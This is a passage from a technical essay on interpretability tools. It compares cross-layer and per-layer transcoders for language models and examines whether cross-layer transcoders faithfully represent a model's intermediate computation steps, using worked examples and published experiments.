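A CLT also has to train on all layers at once, while PLTs can be trained a few layers at a time, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out. They estimate that storing the activations of every layer of Llama 3.2 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. A group training PLTs could store one of the 16 layers at a time, using about 8 terabytes. Harrasse and colleagues say there are few CLT studies because CLTs are hard to train at scale.

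CLT-Forge, an open library for training CLTs, is meant to make this easier. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. At six operations per parameter per token, training this CLT's roughly 20 billion parameters takes about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. At the speed Anthropic assumed in its estimates for Gemma 2, that would take about 20 H100 hours. Real training runs can therefore take several times as many GPU hours as such estimates suggest.

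The library also skips inactive features when computing the CLT's output, a shortcut that Ameisen and colleagues had proposed but not implemented. For a dictionary of this width, skipping becomes faster once fewer than about 100 features are active. The Llama CLT's L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through training.

CLT-Forge compresses the stored activations, not the graphs. Storing each number in 8 bits and then compressing the files makes them up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues also report that this shrinks the files for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to 4, which would be a factor of five. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs but did not train PLTs for comparison.

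Another way to save compute is to cover fewer layers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT that covers only two neighbouring layers of a chess-playing model, partly because compute was limited and partly because those layers seemed the most interpretable. Such a CLT can replace two copies of a feature with one, but it can't shorten a chain of copies that runs through the whole model.

In the joint replication, researchers tested an incremental CLT, a design that needs less computation but still covers every layer. Each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per layer, and its activation at a given layer is the sum of what its encoders have detected up to that layer. An incremental CLT can need as little computation as PLTs with the same total number of features. On GPT-2 small, it performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and about as well as ordinary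 CLTs once the researchers added skip connections.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say it is still an open question why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the model. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear, and that the cross-layer decoder vectors capture how this linear part carries earlier features forward. But skip transcoders, which have a built-in linear map, still score worse than CLTs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B.

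## Whether the shorter path is the one the model takes

A CLT can predict every MLP's output perfectly and still be wrong about which layer computed it. Suppose the MLP at layer 8 computes Denmark by reading the Copenhagen vector in the residual stream. A CLT could learn a layer-1 Copenhagen feature that writes the Denmark vector directly to layer 8's output. As long as Copenhagen at layer 1 always leads to Denmark at layer 8, the prediction error is zero. The difference appears only when a researcher intervenes, for example by erasing Copenhagen from the stream at layer 5. The real MLP at layer 8 then has no Copenhagen vector to read, so it doesn't write Denmark. The CLT still does, because its layer-1 feature activated before the erasure.

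Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the replacement model and the original respond to such changes. They point out that even a CLT with no error on its training text might compute a different function and fail on unfamiliar text. They hope that training on varied text and making the CLT match the output of every MLP, instead of only the final answer, will limit the problem. Neither guarantees faithfulness, and a layer-1 feature that writes Denmark at layer 8 could satisfy both.

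The error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original model exactly on a single prompt, but that doesn't show whether the original model takes the shorter path either. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

### Literal and simplified models

Lindsey and colleagues, who warned about this risk in their 2024 crosscoder note, described moving from neurons to SAE or transcoder features, and then to crosscoders, as a gradual departure from the literal model. Each step removes awkward details of how the model happens to implement a circuit but also moves further from the ground truth. They argued that, with error terms included, the simplified version is "a kind of exact isomorphism" with the original, in the sense that it predicts the same activations at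 every layer. They thought the gain in interpretability would quite plausibly justify the simplification.

That sense of isomorphism covers only the activations the model actually has on a prompt, not the ones it would have if something partway through the computation changed.

This could matter on the Copenhagen prompt, where the CLT graph omits an exchange that appears in the per-layer graph. In the per-layer graph, a set of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, starting a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

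A small calculation shows what the CLT would get wrong. Suppose each of three MLPs adds half the current amount of Denmark to Copenhagen, and half the current amount of Copenhagen to Denmark. The stream starts with 4 units of Copenhagen and none of Denmark. A single layer-1 feature can learn to write everything that the three MLPs write on this prompt. Now suppose that a researcher erases Denmark after layer 1:

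| Copenhagen, Denmark | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, undisturbed | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 7, 6.5 |
| Model, Denmark erased after layer 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 2 | 5, 4 |
| CLT, Denmark erased after layer 1 | 4, 0 | 5, 2 | 7, 4.5 |

Without the erasure, the CLT reproduces the first row exactly. After the erasure, the model ends with 5 units of Copenhagen because Denmark is no longer there to reinforce it. The CLT still ends with 7 because its feature read the stream before the erasure, and that feature's later contributions don't depend on Denmark.

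The feedback appears in a PLT graph, which is also an approximation. The direct test would be to erase the Denmark vector in the original model and measure whether later MLPs write less of the Copenhagen vector. Ameisen and colleagues don't report this experiment for this prompt, which is presumably why they state their conclusion conditionally.

### Perturbing both models in the same way

*Circuit Tracing* reports a more general test, which makes the same change in the 18-layer research model and its local replacement model and compares the effects. The test freezes the attention patterns in both models, then disturbs the residual stream at one token position by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or changing an earlier feature. At each later layer, it subtracts the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones in each model and compares the two resulting vectors.

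One layer after the disturbance, the vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. To put these numbers in context, suppose the error is divided by the squared length of the real change. Predicting no change at all then gives an error of 1. If the predicted change is $r$ times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is $c$, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

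With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this is 0.4. The two figures therefore fit a prediction that is about the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the right direction. Such a prediction is useful but far from exact, even after only one layer.

The discrepancies compound in later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets worse gradually, but its size can be far off. For example, a prediction that is twice as long as the actual change, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, has an error of 2.6, which is much worse than predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is responsible, because the original model rescales a disturbed stream and the local replacement model doesn't.

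Larger dictionaries were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. They also reconstruct the MLP outputs better, so in this experiment better reconstruction did not improve faithfulness.

PLTs did not do clearly better than CLTs, although they should have if merging across layers were the main cause of these errors. The two had broadly the same cosine similarities. The PLTs' normalized error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest PLTs it accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from its shorter routes, which makes sense because every additional transcoder on a route adds its own error. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of merging, because the two designs also differ in how accurately they reconstruct each MLP, and the two effects could offset each other.

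Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether a graph's influence scores predict effects in the original model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in every later feature, relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this shows that features with high influence scores tend to have large effects, but not that the scores match the size of those effects. In a similar test on the model's output, a feature's influence along all routes predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than its activation alone.

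### Double-counting and constrained patching

Changing a CLT feature in the original model is harder than it sounds because the feature writes to many layers. Adding the change at every layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice.

In the earlier chain, the MLPs at layers 1, 2 and 3 each double the Copenhagen in the stream, bringing it from 1 unit to 8. A researcher who wants to double the merged feature's activation adds another 1, 2 and 4 units at the three layers, expecting a total of 15. But the MLPs still respond to the stream. After layer 1 the stream contains 3 units instead of 2, so the MLP at layer 2 writes 3. The researcher adds 2 more, which makes 8. The MLP at layer 3 then writes 8 and the researcher adds 4, bringing the total to 20, so the intervention has added 12 units instead of 7.

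Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance (2, 4 and 8 in this example) and fix them at these values up to a chosen layer, which gives the intended total of 15. After that layer, the model runs normally except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

The drawback is that no MLP within the range can respond to the change. The test assumes that the CLT is right about what each of those layers would write, which is the point in dispute. Suppose a layer-1 Copenhagen feature wrongly writes Denmark at layer 8. If the patch runs from layer 1 to layer 8, the researcher has changed Denmark directly, and features at layer 9 that read Denmark will respond as the graph predicts. The experiment would succeed even though the real layer 8 gets Denmark by reading a Copenhagen vector at its own input.

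Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. With attention frozen, direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the experiment adds a known vector to the residual stream and the target feature responds to it through fixed weights. When the patch ends at the target's own layer, success is guaranteed, so only the knock-on effects are a real test. If a graph shows the Copenhagen feature exciting the Denmark feature, which in turn raises the probability of the answer, suppressing Copenhagen automatically lowers Denmark, and only the resulting change in the answer's probability is informative.

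A seven-step path implies several knock-on effects that an experiment could refute. When a CLT collapses the path into one direct edge, most of those predictions disappear, and the one that remains is almost guaranteed to hold. Part of the 0.72 correlation may be guaranteed in the same way, because the patches covered the removed feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects are easiest to confirm.

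Another procedure, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range, so it includes the knock-on effects. But it takes those effects from the replacement model, and errors can cascade as features are repeatedly encoded and decoded. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking an edge.

Their case studies use still coarser tests. They usually changed a whole supernode at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their activation to change the output noticeably. These experiments are good evidence that the features matter to the answer, but they rarely distinguish a route through five layers from one that skips them.

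### A Boolean circuit with two real steps

In a language model nobody knows the true circuit, so it is difficult to prove that a CLT has it wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network whose circuit they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It calculates

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

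where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLPs and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons, which detect the ways in which each pair can differ:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second MLP has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

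For example, if $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If $c$ changes to −1, $g$ drops to 0 and so does $i$. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

A CLT doesn't have to reproduce the second step. A feature in the first layer can recognize a complete input. For example,

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

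is 1 for the input just described and 0 for the other 15. This feature can write $e$ and $g$ to the first MLP's output and $i$ to the second's. With one such feature for every input that has a nonzero output, the CLT becomes a lookup table and needs no features in the second layer. If the outputs keep their original scale, the number of active features is:

| Inputs | How many | Active features, two-step circuit | Active features, lookup table |
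|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all inputs | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The lookup table needs 12 features in the dictionary and the real circuit needs only five, but the lookup table has fewer features active at a time. A sparsity penalty applies to active features and not to the size of the dictionary, so it favours the lookup table.

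Lange and colleagues gave their CLT 32 features per layer. With a strong enough penalty, it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the expression is true, and the other four cancelled intermediate values when one of the XORs was false. On each true input, one feature was active, compared with three in the real circuit. On the other inputs, two or three were active.

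The trained CLT thus averages about two active features per input, more than either column of the table, so it did not find the sparsest solution. The extra features may arise because Lange and colleagues standardized the outputs before training, which turns an output of zero into a nonzero target. The PLTs had a similar number of active features but did recover the second step. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when the expression was true.

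The form of the CLT's penalty gives it a further reason to skip the second layer. Take a first-layer feature with activation 1 that writes $e$ and $g$, each with length 1. Its joined decoder norm is $\sqrt{2}$. If it also writes $i$, the norm rises to $\sqrt{3}$. With the tanh penalty and $c = 1$, the extra cost is

$$\tanh(\sqrt{3}) - \tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.94 - 0.89 = 0.05.$$

A separate second-layer feature that writes $i$ would incur a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, about fifteen times as much. The same reduction in penalty lets one Copenhagen feature replace several copies, and it applies whether the later layer repeats the feature or computes something new from it.

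Erasing $e$ between the two MLPs, on an input for which the expression is true, shows that the CLT's circuit is wrong. In the network, $i$ falls from 1 to $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, but in the CLT it stays at 1. An ordinary attribution graph would not reveal this mistake, because the reconstruction is perfect. The error nodes would have no errors to represent, and the wrong circuit would have completeness and replacement scores of 1.

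Lange and colleagues wanted to know which algorithm this network uses, and it uses two steps. A fair objection is that the CLT's solution is also a good algorithm, since a network with one MLP could compute the same function. A more serious limitation is the size of the example, which has only 16 possible inputs, whereas 20 binary inputs would have more than a million combinations. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible in larger problems, which would force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps.

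### Signs of the same problem in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two language models. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, using 100 million tokens of web text. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar at every layer, even though they had trained all the layers jointly to make the comparison fair.

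The Gemma 2 2B experiment used existing dictionaries and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token. These contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but nearly all of them came from layers 0 and 1 with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

One would expect both results if CLTs skip intermediate steps, but also if they work as intended. A merged feature belongs to the earliest layer where the CLT can read it, so correctly merging seven copies of the same Copenhagen feature also moves activity towards the start of the model. The shift measures how much a CLT merges, but not whether it merges the right things. The Gemma dictionaries also came from different groups, so their training may account for some of the difference.

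The more informative evidence comes from a passage of the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Two groups of late-layer features are important in the PLT graph. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. If this graph is right, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with something specific to the licence.

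The verb features also activated outside the licence, on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Pushing the features to negative values changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and an invented licence gave similar results. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph connected the "sell" features mainly to layers 0 and 1, where features responded to individual words or were active almost everywhere. Someone reading only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the whole phrase.

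The steering experiment is reasonable evidence that the original model contains something the CLT omits. It is weaker evidence that the model uses it for this prediction, because steering hard against a direction that favours present-tense verbs should make those verbs less likely wherever the activation came from. A single CLT may also lack a feature for reasons such as its size or training. Lange and colleagues call the evidence from language models preliminary and allow that the CLT could be right here and the PLTs could show a step that doesn't exist.

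### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

That last possibility is a real one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that a transcoder for a single layer can learn a mechanism its model doesn't have. His toy model calculates the absolute value of each input with two neurons per input:

$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that detected this input and produced the whole output at once. The model has no such mechanism and processes the repeated input like any other.

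The incentive is the same as in the Boolean network. Memorizing the repeated input takes one active feature instead of the three that the true solution needs. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. In the licence example, the licence occurs thousands of times in the training text, so a transcoder could memorize it by itself.

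Olah also gives a reason why such errors are limited. A transcoder has to match the model's state after each step, using only one nonlinear operation. He compares this to sorting algorithms, where two programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. The constraint is weaker for a CLT. It must also match the output at every layer, but it doesn't have to calculate each output from the state just before it. For example, it can produce layer 8's output from what it read at layer 1, without using the state at layer 7.

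*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures how far an ordinary transcoder falls short on a test model whose true features are known. The transcoder's normalized error was only 0.01, but its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE's decoder vectors did worse, at 0.465. A transcoder can therefore reconstruct almost perfectly even when its features are only roughly right.

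*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. It compares Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output of an MLP responds to a small change in each input. In late layers, a sparse set of the MLP's own neurons matched the original MLP's Jacobian better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with that Jacobian came from features that closely resembled single neurons.

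Both CLTs and PLTs can distort the model's computation, but a PLT can reveal some errors that a CLT hides, because it has to reconstruct each layer's output from that layer's own input. If the two graphs differ at an intermediate step, a researcher at least knows where to intervene.

The usual defence of CLT graphs is that researchers test them on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives an example in which researchers replaced a transcoder feature for Texas with one for California, and the original model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the state is a real intermediate step, and a reason to place some trust in a CLT that finds such a step. The defence is weaker for steps missing from the graph, because researchers can't suppress a verb feature that the CLT never learned.

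### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues suggested several changes to CLTs but had not systematically tested any of them. They thought the most promising was to replace the joined norm with the sum of a feature's decoder norms, as in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders.

Summing the norms may not be enough by itself, because the penalty still levels off if the sum goes inside the same tanh. In the Boolean example, adding $i$ to the first-layer feature would raise its penalty from $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$ to $\tanh(2.41) \approx 0.98$, an increase of about 0.10, while a separate feature would add 0.76. Applying tanh to each layer's norm separately and then adding the results would remove this difference. In an informal trial of summed norms in CLTs for Qwen 3, the distribution of active features over the layers changed little, which fits this calculation.

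Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, limiting features to five layers each would reduce the number of layer pairs that need decoder vectors from 3,240 to about 390, so training would take much less compute. A layer-1 Copenhagen feature could no longer write Denmark at layer 8. But features could still skip a step between neighbouring layers, as in the Boolean network, and a feature that persists through the whole model would again need several copies.

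Olah proposes a more direct remedy called Jacobian matching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also lists as a possible solution. It adds a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Computing the full matrices would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average. In his toy model, this removed the memorized feature, though it left some of the others slightly rotated. He doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. When a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, part of the Jacobian reflects those other things, and a good transcoder should leave that part out. Training might also lower the penalty artificially by producing features with large weights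 that are barely active.

Olah tested the method on single-layer transcoders. For a CLT, it would expose the shortcut in the Boolean network, because when the expression is true, a small change in $e$ changes the second MLP's output by the same amount but doesn't change the CLT's prediction. But amplification looks the same by this measure. In the doubling chain, the MLP at layer 3 writes one more unit of Copenhagen for each unit it reads, whereas a merged layer-1 feature doesn't respond to changes at layer 3. To match these derivatives in full, a CLT would again need separate Copenhagen features at layers 2 and 3, which would make the path as long as it is with per-layer transcoders.
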